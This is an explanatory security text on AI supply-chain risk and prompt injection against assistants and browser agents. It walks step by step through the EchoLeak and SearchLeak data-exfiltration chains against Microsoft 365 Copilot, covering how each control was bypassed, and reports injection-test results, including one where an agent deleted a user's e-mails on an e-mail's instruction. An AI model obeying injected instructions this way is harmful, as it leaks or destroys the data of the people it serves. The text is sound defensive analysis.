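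Suppose the online shop runs a gateway with keys to four providers, each with a spending limit of €5,000 a month. Malware that steals the keys could cost the shop up to €20,000 in a month. If the same machine also holds the password to the customer database, the malware takes that too, and the shop could face the €2 million leak. The assessor should therefore rate the impact of a compromised package by what the machine can reach, however small the package is. Moving the gateway to a machine with no other credentials would protect the customer database from this attack.

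A compromised gateway could also read or change everything that passes between a company's programs and its models. The malware in these two attacks targeted credentials, but an assessor should treat altered model answers as a separate threat.

### What to list, and who controls it

An inventory for an AI system needs to cover more than the packages its programmers chose.

| Component | What to record | What can go wrong |
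|---|---|---|
| Packages | Exact version and hash of each package, including those that other packages bring in | A new release steals credentials |
| Containers | The image's hash, because a label such as "latest" can point to a different image tomorrow | An automatic update fetches a malicious image |
| Model files | Source, file format, hash and the model it was adapted from | The file runs code when a program loads it |
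| Tool servers | Operator, permissions and the packages each one depends on | The server installs a package that nobody reviewed |
| Hosted models | Provider, model version, data sent and keys used | The provider changes the model or its hosting without notice |
| Hardware drivers | Versions of drivers and of ready-compiled code for AI chips | The compiled code contains something malicious that is hard to inspect |

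The list should include build systems, programmers' laptops and security tools. The attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a security tool that was never part of a finished LiteLLM release.

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, adds input and output filters, the parts of the retrieval system, and caches of earlier answers. These caches can leak one customer's data to another. The paper also describes how control over the infrastructure depends on where the model runs.

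| Arrangement | What the company controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own hardware | Everything, including checks that hardware and software are genuine | Nothing |
| The company's software on rented cloud machines | Operating systems, virtual machines, gateways and access rules | Physical servers, storage and network |
| A managed AI service | Some network settings, access rules and oversight of the data it sends | Hosting, tuning and running the model |

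With a managed service, as with VibeCoder, the company can check little of the provider's work. LiteLLM doesn't fit neatly into one row, because a company can rent all its models and still run the gateway itself. The model providers can't protect keys that malware steals from the company's own server. Naming a person responsible for each component is therefore better than classing the whole system as "managed".

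### Model files that run code

A model file mostly holds numbers, but loading one can run malicious code if it was saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call almost any function, including one that starts another program. Python follows them while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. The malicious models that researchers found on Hugging Face exploited this weakness.

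Safetensors is a safer format because it stores the numbers and a description of their layout, with no instructions to execute. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends banning pickle and also counts ONNX, another model format, among the safe alternatives. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, are more cautious about ONNX because an attacker may be able to add custom operations to a file. A safe format does not protect against a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned training data.

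### Software and AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, their versions and suppliers, and how they depend on one another. An AI bill of materials adds the model, its training and test data, licences, performance, and limits on use. It can also record the original model if the current one was adapted from another.

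Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory designed a detailed AI bill of materials and tried it on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Filling it in by hand took too much work to do at scale. Many answers were unpublished or depended on developer statements that nobody could check. Even a complete list did not show how the components might combine to create a weakness.

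The researchers therefore developed the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which replaces some of the statements with automated tests. It has 41 fields covering a model's identity, file safety, structure, behaviour and evaluation. In a trial with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the loader blocked a file in an unsafe format and another in which the researchers had changed a single byte. A buyer can repeat these checks, which produce a definite result.

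The behavioural tests were much less conclusive. A probe for contaminated training data, at a setting meant to flag 5% of clean samples, caught half of the contaminated ones, but its detection rate in a control test was 27%. The trial had only 30 samples. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such probes to decide what to investigate, not whether to accept a model.

AIRS leaves out tools, connectors, retrieval stores and agents. This makes the evidence easier to verify but understates the risk of the whole system. A company could have run AIRS on every model it used in March and still had its keys stolen, because the malware was in a package that connects to models. The malware reached FutureSearch's laptop through a tool server, which is also outside the framework's scope. An assessor needs an ordinary SBOM for the surrounding software as well as AIRS results for the model.

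### Can an inventory help against a new attack?

An inventory doesn't stop a new compromise. When the tool server fetched LiteLLM 1.82.8, no database listed that version as malicious, so even a complete SBOM would not have triggered an alert. The malware also ran during installation, possibly before any program could add the new version to an inventory.

Defenders of inventories reply that an inventory shortens the search after an attack. LiteLLM's notice gives this some support, since it includes user-contributed programs that search the logs of past build jobs for the two malicious versions. A company that already recorded what each job installed could have checked for them with one query. The time saved can matter a great deal. In October, a company that learned of the attack when PyPI withdrew the package had less than three hours before the attacker was known to be testing stolen credentials.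 The reply is plausible but unproven, because none of this evidence measures how much faster companies with an inventory were.

It also depends on what the inventory records. *Detecting supply chain attacks at scale with Deep Search* describes a search of the code projects in Sourcegraph's index for files that listed either malicious version. The search found none, because projects that accept the newest version don't list a specific version. It could identify projects at risk, but not which of them had installed the malware. To determine that, the company needs a record of what each machine installed and when.

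Other controls can prevent the installation. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package, and the installer rejects anything else. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, which is a rule against installing versions newer than a set age, such as three days. The malicious releases in March and October were all removed within three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked them. It would also delay urgent security fixes unless the company makes exceptions for them. A cooldown works only if someone else finds the malware before it ends, and in March the malware was found because a bug froze a laptop.

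If malware does get in, the company has to revoke every credential the malware could have reached. LiteLLM's team knew in May which key to revoke, but the key still worked in October. An inventory should therefore list the keys on each machine, name someone who can revoke them, and record when that person did so.

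## How an e-mail could make Microsoft's office assistant leak data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal a company's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, using only the text of an e-mail. Unlike the attackers who compromised LiteLLM, they did not need to run their own code on the victim's machines. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's e-mails, files and chats. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

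### The path of the e-mail

Only a company's own employees can use its Copilot, but anyone can send those employees an e-mail, and Copilot searches their mailboxes. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account of the attack:

1. An outsider sends an employee an e-mail with instructions to put confidential information into a web address.
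2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the passages that seem most relevant, including part of the e-mail as well as internal files. The researchers made this more likely by writing one long e-mail with sections on many subjects that employees ask about.
3. The model receives the question, the files and the e-mail as a single text, and follows the outsider's instructions.
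4. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains the confidential information.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the information in it, to the outsider's server.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question, but this is a normal use of the tool.

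Microsoft had placed controls at several points on this path.

| Stage | Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The e-mail arrives | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The e-mail addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Copilot retrieves it | No effective separation of outsiders' e-mails from internal files | The model received both together |
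| The model writes an answer | No enforced boundary between information and instructions | The model followed the e-mail |
| The answer contains an outside address | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but not a less common one |
| The browser loads the image | A content security policy, which lists the sites that may supply images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any other address on request |
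| The employee reads the answer | Copilot's references to its sources | The e-mail told the model not to mention it |

The researchers bypassed the controls on outgoing data one at a time. Their first version worked only if the employee clicked a link. Another used an image instead, but required the employee to have accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Using the Teams service removed that condition too. An assessor who had seen only the first version might have rated the attack's likelihood as low because it depended on a click.

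Ravia calls the third stage an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later case study based on public information, traces the problem to retrieval. It argues that Copilot broke the principle of least privilege when it retrieved an outsider's e-mail to answer a question about internal matters.

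### What is known about real attacks

Nobody has reported a real theft through EchoLeak. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports the same, citing Microsoft's advisory. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its entry of 14 June 2025, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces.

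These statements are probably not independent, because Microsoft runs the service and holds most of the evidence. A victim would have had little chance of noticing the theft. Microsoft had a better chance, since the stolen information would have passed through its Teams service, but Ravia does not explain how Microsoft checked.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the researchers reported it, and published its advisory on 11 June. Customers were exposed during those months without knowing. As far as Ravia knows, no setting that a company's administrators could change would have prevented the attack.

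Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists flaws similar to EchoLeak in more than a dozen products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. An assessor examining Copilot in early 2025 therefore had almost two years of warnings about this kind of leak. Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production AI system is too strong. Ravia makes the narrower claim that it was the first such flaw in a widely used product that needed no particular action from the victim and did not restrict what the attacker could take.

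### A similar leak in 2026

A year after EchoLeak, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. This one needed a single click on a genuine Microsoft link, and it combined three weaknesses:

- Copilot's search page treated text inside the link as instructions to the model.
- Copilot made images in an answer harmless only after it had finished writing, but the browser loaded them while the answer was still appearing.
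- Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was on the list of approved sites and would fetch an address supplied by the attacker.

According to Varonis, the attack needed all three. It could have exposed e-mails, meeting details and company files. In the demonstration, it took an e-mail subject line containing a security code, which an attacker could use to break into an account on a different service.

SearchLeak's last step was almost the same as EchoLeak's, with Bing in place of Teams. Microsoft had closed one route, but another service on its approved list offered a similar one. The first step differed because SearchLeak's instructions arrived in a link, so a rule that kept outsiders' e-mails away from Copilot would have stopped EchoLeak but not SearchLeak. An assessor needs to treat everything that reaches the model as a possible source of instructions, including the address of the page it runs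 on.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records that the company had fully fixed SearchLeak and knew of no exploitation. Taler's *Reprompt* (2026) had already described the technique of hiding instructions in a link, in an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists another information leak in the office version, from March, also with no known exploitation.

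### Two rules about combinations

Most of the components involved in EchoLeak worked roughly as intended. The retrieval system found text related to the question, the model followed an instruction, the browser loaded an image from an approved site, and Teams fetched the address it received. The injection classifier and the link filter missed things they should have caught, but fixing them would have left the same combination of components in place for the next attacker. An assessor who examined each component separately could have approved nearly all of them.

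Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Taint tracing found all three in VibeCoder. Willison advises people who connect their own tools to an agent to avoid this combination, because nobody knows how to make a model ignore malicious instructions every time. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security.

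Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must have some other reliable way to check them.

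Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. Suppose an assistant reads incoming e-mails and can delete company files, but cannot send anything out. It has all three of Meta's properties, because an outsider's e-mail could make it delete the files, but only two parts of the trifecta, because an outsider couldn't use it to steal data.

Developers can also apply the rule to a single session rather than a whole product. An agent can start by researching on the open internet without access to private data, then switch permanently to internal files once it can no longer communicate externally. Any hostile instructions it picked up online may still be in its context, but they can no longer cause a data leak. If the agent can also change internal files, the developer has to switch off that ability too.

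### One assistant in three settings

An assistant might search a collection of documents, answer questions and display images from the web. Its rating under both rules depends on what it can read.

| Setting | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages only | Every page | Only what the user types | Image addresses | Two properties; acceptable if users type nothing confidential |
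| One user's mailbox | Any e-mail from outside | The user's correspondence | Image addresses | All three; needs a change or supervision |
| A law firm's whole archive | Opponents' letters, clients' files, evidence | Every client's affairs | Image addresses | All three; needs a change or supervision |

In the first setting, a hostile page could still make the assistant give a false answer. Meta accepts that its rule does not prevent this. A user might also type in a secret, for example by asking for news about a company that their employer plans to buy.

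In the mailbox example, the developer could remove any of the three properties. Restricting the assistant to e-mails from trusted people would reduce the untrusted content, although an attacker might take over a trusted person's account. Removing the private data would defeat the assistant's purpose. The least disruptive change is to stop the assistant from displaying outside images and links, because it can still summarise e-mails without them.

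Both rules give the same result for the law firm as for the mailbox, but the law firm's risk is much greater. Suppose any question has a 1 in 5,000 chance of retrieving a planted document. One person who asks 20 questions a day has about a 0.4% daily chance of retrieving it. If 200 lawyers each ask 20 questions a day, the daily chance that at least one of them retrieves it is about 55%. A planted document might come up less often in a larger archive, where it competes with more text, but many more people would be searching for something like it. The impact is also greater because the answer might contain the secrets of clients who have nothing to do with that document.

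The firm can't treat its archive as trusted, because much of it came from outside. It could limit each search to one client's files, which would protect the other clients. Those files could still contain both an opponent's letter and the client's confidential advice, so the firm should also remove outside images and links from the assistant's answers. Neither measure would stop the assistant from showing one client's secrets to a lawyer at the firm who represents a competitor, which can happen without an attacker and without data leaving the firm.

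### The cost of following the rules

Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how many uses of agents the trifecta restricts. The agents people most want often read messages from strangers, have access to the user's private information and act on both. Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming e-mails, searches old ones and sends replies, so it has all three properties.

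Meta would still allow such an assistant if a person approves what it sends. Evoke Security (2025), which makes security products and so has a commercial interest, objects that this shifts the burden to users, who are known to fail at it. The objection is sound. Meta concedes that people may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval is disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background. It is researching whether other AI systems could do some of the checking, although a checker that reads the same hostile text might be vulnerable to the same attack.

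A developer can often narrow a property without removing it. Meta describes a travel assistant that opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it constructs itself. This control would stop EchoLeak because the stolen information was part of a constructed address. Some information could still leak through the choice of address. If an attacker could see which of 1,024 pages the assistant opened, each choice would reveal up to 10 bits, so two choices could reveal a six-digit security code. But the attacker would have to observe visits to trusted sites, which is much harder than receiving a whole document in one request.

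Reddy and Gujral's comparison of defences also favours controls on outgoing data. They judge that a list of permitted addresses, a stricter content security policy or an image server that accepts only signed addresses would each have stopped the automatic leak. In the comparison, they don't say this about keeping outside e-mails apart from internal files, but elsewhere they write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used strangers' e-mails to answer questions about internal projects. The second judgement is more convincing, because a model can't follow instructions in an e-mail it never receives. They ran no experiments, so the comparison is an informed opinion.

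The rules exclude some products, at least in their most convenient form. A law firm would find it hard to justify a fully automatic assistant that reads strangers' e-mails, can access the whole archive and can write to anyone. A person organising a local choir might reasonably accept the same design, because the worst leak would be a list of rehearsal dates and phone numbers.

### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

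The rules would be less important if developers could make models immune to injected instructions, but the UK's NCSC doubts that they will. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases. Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing text to the database as a value. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it has no built-in distinction between values and commands for a developer to enforce. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

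He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special access that someone with less access tricks into acting for them. In EchoLeak, the outsider couldn't open the company's files, but Copilot could. David C's advice follows from this comparison:

- Assume that an attacker who controls the text can use every tool the model can use, and rate the impact accordingly.
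- When the model reads something from an outsider, reduce its permissions to what that outsider should have.
- Enforce limits with ordinary code, and don't rely on blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always reword them.
- Record failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries.
- If the remaining risk is still too high, consider not using a language model.

Other people are more optimistic. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's rule, calls prompt injection unsolved but notes that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still maintained it could be fixed. Meta presents its rule as necessary only until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

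David C shows that a model has no guaranteed boundary between information and instructions, but not how low the attack success rate can go. People also receive facts and commands through the same language, and most can tell that a stranger's letter has no authority over them. Training might make models similarly hard to fool, but an assessor can't count on that yet. Even a low success rate is not enough protection if an attacker can try thousands of times to get data from a valuable archive.

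David C also cites history as a reason for urgency. Attacks on databases became known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after developers had built many websites on unprotected databases. Companies are now adding language models to their products in much the same way.

### What the severity scores measure

EchoLeak has two official severity scores, 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10. Both use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. The CVSS base score reflects the features of a flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. In GCVE's record, Microsoft and NIST's US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave the same ratings for six of the eight features.

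| Feature | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
| Difficulty | Low | Low |
| Access needed beforehand | None | None |
| Action needed from the victim | None | None |
| Scope (whether the harm crosses into a part with separate access rules) | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
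| Loss of availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

The first four features give an exploitability value of 3.89. When the scope is unchanged, the formula is

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 3.89,

rounded up to one decimal place. C, I and A stand for the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if there is none. The NVD's ratings give 6.42 × 0.56 + 3.89 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5. A changed scope has a steeper formula, which would raise this to 8.6, and Microsoft's low loss of integrity brings it to 9.3.

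Both answers about scope are defensible, because the e-mail crossed from outside the company into its private files but did so inside one Microsoft service. FIRST (2023) removed the scope feature in version 4.0, so this disagreement would not arise under that version.

SearchLeak shows how much such judgements matter. Microsoft called it critical on its own severity scale but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5 (medium). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that the NVD gave it 7.5 because it assumed the victim did not have to do anything. Microsoft's judgement on that point seems better, since the victim had to click a link.

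Microsoft scored SearchLeak 2.8 points lower than EchoLeak. The click accounts for 1.1 of those points. The other 1.7 come from Microsoft rating scope and integrity differently, although both attacks sent private company data to an outsider. With EchoLeak's ratings for scope and integrity, SearchLeak would have scored 8.2.

Even a perfectly consistent base score would leave out the setting. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states plainly that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, advises adding an analysis of the context. CVSS has optional environmental ratings for this purpose. Starting from the NVD's 7.5, an assessor might use them as follows:

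- With public web pages only, the loss of confidentiality is low, because only the user's questions could leak. The score falls to 5.3.
- With one user's mailbox and ordinary confidentiality needs, the score stays at 7.5.
- With the law firm's archive, confidentiality is especially important, so its value counts one and a half times. The score is 6.42 × 0.84 + 3.89 = 9.28, which rounds up to 9.3.

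These adjustments put the settings in a sensible order. They still don't account for how many clients would be harmed, how many lawyers might retrieve the planted document or whether anyone wants to attack the firm. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* describes a newer scale (version 0.8, March 2026) that adds factors such as an agent's autonomy and the range of its tools. Those two factors would distinguish a chatbot from an agent that makes payments, but they are the same for the mailbox and the archive.

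Forecasts of exploitation need the same caution. On 16 November 2026, GCVE's record listed a 7% chance that EchoLeak would be exploited within 30 days, higher than the chance for about 94% of catalogued vulnerabilities. Yet Microsoft had fixed the flaw a year and a half earlier, and because only Microsoft hosts Copilot, no customer could still be running an old copy.

Neither official score could help a customer decide how urgently to install a fix, because Microsoft had already repaired the service when it published the advisory. EchoLeak and SearchLeak are more useful to the law firm as evidence about the next flaw. Before it connects Copilot to the archive, the firm should estimate what data an attacker could steal with a single successful e-mail.

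## Testing browser agents against hidden instructions

The law firm would also want to know how likely a hostile e-mail is to succeed, which developers of browser agents try to measure. A browser agent reads web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms for its user, often in the user's own browser, where it can reach every site the user is logged in to. Testers hide instructions in the pages and e-mails the agent reads, then count how often it carries them out. The attack success rate depends on the attacks they choose as well as on the agent.

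### The first figures for Claude in Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a 1,000-user trial of an extension that lets Claude act in the Chrome browser. Anthropic had tested it with 123 hostile cases covering 29 scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an e-mail claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's e-mails without asking. With the safeguards, the success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types that exist only in browsers, such as form fields invisible to humans, it fell from 35.7% to 0%.

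Anthropic ran these tests in autonomous mode, in which Claude carries out most actions without asking. In the default mode, Claude asks before it makes a purchase, publishes anything or shares personal data, so an attentive user would stop some of the attacks that succeeded in the tests. Anthropic also blocked financial sites and said it wanted attack success rates much closer to zero before a wider release. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to see how releasing such an agent without complete protection could be a good idea.

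The figure is also less precise than it looks. If the 123 cases were a random sample of independent attacks, a result of 11.2% would be consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 18%. The real uncertainty is greater because several cases shared each scenario, so they were not independent.

### What the newer figures measure

Later in 2025, Anthropic tested the extension again with a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. As Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* explains, the attacker was now a program that tried and combined many techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic gave these success rates:

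| Model | Model alone | With the earlier safeguards | With the new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The new safeguards, which come with the extension and include classifiers that scan untrusted content for injections, made more difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4, the oldest model in the table, did better with them than Opus 4.5 did without them. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 4.5 should therefore start from the 8.0% figure, unless it adds equally good safeguards.

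Of the attacks the agent encountered, 1.4% succeeded. If every attack had an independent 1.4% chance of succeeding, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time. Anthropic wrote that a rate of 1% is still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune.

The rate has since fallen further. Anthropic tells users of the extension that, in internal tests that combine known techniques, attacks succeed against Claude Opus 4.8 less than 0.08% of the time. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios.

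Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents, built a benchmark from the attacks that worked across many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the tests Anthropic ran before release, gives results for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks try to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money.

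| Model | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | | | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another developer, and most of the others were between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. These differences are large, but the models did not run under identical conditions. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special protections against injection, while Gray Swan tested the others through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test.

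The benchmark covers coding, the use of software tools, and work through a graphical interface, where the agent looks at a screen and clicks. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 0.3% in coding, 0.0% with tools and 4.1% in the graphical interface. For a buyer of a browser agent, the 4.1% is more relevant than the 1.0%, because graphical interface work is the closest to what a browser agent does.

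The measured rate also depends heavily on the choice of attacks. The Decoder gives Opus 5's July rate, on an earlier version of the benchmark, as 2.0% after 15 attempts. In September, the same model's rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, which probably explains most of the rise, although it had also changed some of the test conditions. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Comparing Opus 5's July figure with Fable 5's September figure would make Fable 5's rate look more than three times as high as Opus 5's, but in the September figures it is only about a third higher.

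### Attackers who adapt

Most published attack success rates come from attacks written before the tested model existed, but real attackers can study the agent they want to hijack and write new ones. In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the difference in success rates between the two kinds of attack.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used AgentDojo, a free test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary task from its user and comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack counts as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task.

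The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with testers from the UK's AISI to write attacks specifically for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. They tested the attacks on office tasks they hadn't used to write them, so the result didn't come from tailoring an attack to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the victim's system.

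An assessor who used the standard test would have recorded 11% and had no reason to doubt it. The new model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor did, but that improvement helped little against new ones.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same weakness in published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). Stronger adaptive attacks bypassed these defences. As the title suggests, a developer has to choose and release a defence first, and the attacker can then look for a way around it. The order may favour the defender in data poisoning, but a browser agent has to deal with each hostile page as it arrives.

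Public contests are one way to keep up with new attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one by Gray Swan in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but each faced about 19,000 attempts on average, and a model that failed only once in that many would be very robust. The more useful finding for a buyer is that the models differed sharply in how well they resisted, and capability alone did not explain the differences.

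Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. Anthropic reports benchmark results only for models that were not targets in the contests, because attackers tailor their attacks to the targets, which then tend to do worse on the benchmark. That makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that nobody wrote these 1,804 attacks for Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 is more robust than the models the contestants attacked, its low score will understate what someone working directly against it could achieve.

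An adaptive test can also overstate the risk. The 81% came from professional testers working with government support, and few criminals would put that much effort into robbing one person. But they might not have to, since one skilled person can write an attack that others copy.

### Repeated attempts

As with the online shop's assistant, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, each with success probability *p*, is

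1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Several published tests report results for both single and repeated attempts, so one can compare the formula with what actually happened.

When CAISI repeated five of the attackers' tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The Decoder reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

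| Test | First attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, September 2026 benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |

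The formula overestimated the attack success rate every time, and by more as the number of attempts increased. This is probably because the first-attempt rate averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of falling for each attempt in half of all scenarios and no chance in the other half, however many attempts the attacker makes. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts 63% after 100 attempts. The true figure is 87% in the vulnerable half and 0% in the rest, or 43% overall.

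This is only partly good news for the buyer, because the published 43% is an average across scenarios. If the buyer's own use is in the vulnerable half, the risk is 87%, and the buyer couldn't tell that from the average.

CAISI found that success rates differed widely between its five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The rate was low for stealing data in bulk but high for downloading and running a malicious program, after which an attacker could do almost anything on the user's computer. The average of 57% gives a harmless e-mail the same weight as a ransom demand. A buyer should ask for the rate for each kind of harm, because the average can't be used to match likelihood with impact.

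The formula also overstates the risk if the vendor notices the first 20 failures and blocks the sender, and understates it if the attacker learns from each failure.

The outcomes of an attack on different users are not independent. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one e-mail to a thousand inboxes. Suppose the attack has a 0.1% success rate. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker could expect one victim and would have a 63% chance of at least one. If the same text works on every copy of the agent or on none, there is a 99.9% chance that nothing happens and a 0.1% chance that all thousand users lose their data on the same day. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but a company with a thousand employees using the same agent should worry much more about the second.

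### When no attack succeeds

A result of 0% doesn't mean that the true rate is zero, just as 100 failed attacks on VibeCoder would not rule out a rate of 3%. When *n* independent attacks all fail, the highest rate *p* that the test leaves reasonably possible comes from setting the chance of that result to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios, that is 3/129, or about 2.3%. This is consistent with near-immunity, but it is also consistent with an agent that fails in one scenario out of 43. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 independent attacks without a single success.

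Attempts that repeat the same attack aren't independent, so 3,000 of them provide less evidence than 3,000 different attacks would. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. If there were only 14 scenarios, the evidence that safeguards help comes from a difference of three scenarios, despite the thousands of attempts.

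The rule also applies only to the kind of attack that the developer tested. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, so by the rule the true attack success rate there was probably below 1.5%. But in the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Likewise, buyers could not infer anything about other attack types from Anthropic's August 2025 result of 0% on four browser-specific types.

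When a success rate is very low but not zero, it helps to know the number of successes. Anthropic's breakdown of the Fable 5.1 runs shows five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. With so few successes, the true rate for these attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%. The difference between 0.07% and Opus 5's 0.4% is too large to be due to chance if the runs were independent, but a difference between 0.07% and 0.1% could easily be due to chance.

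### From a vendor's figure to a likelihood

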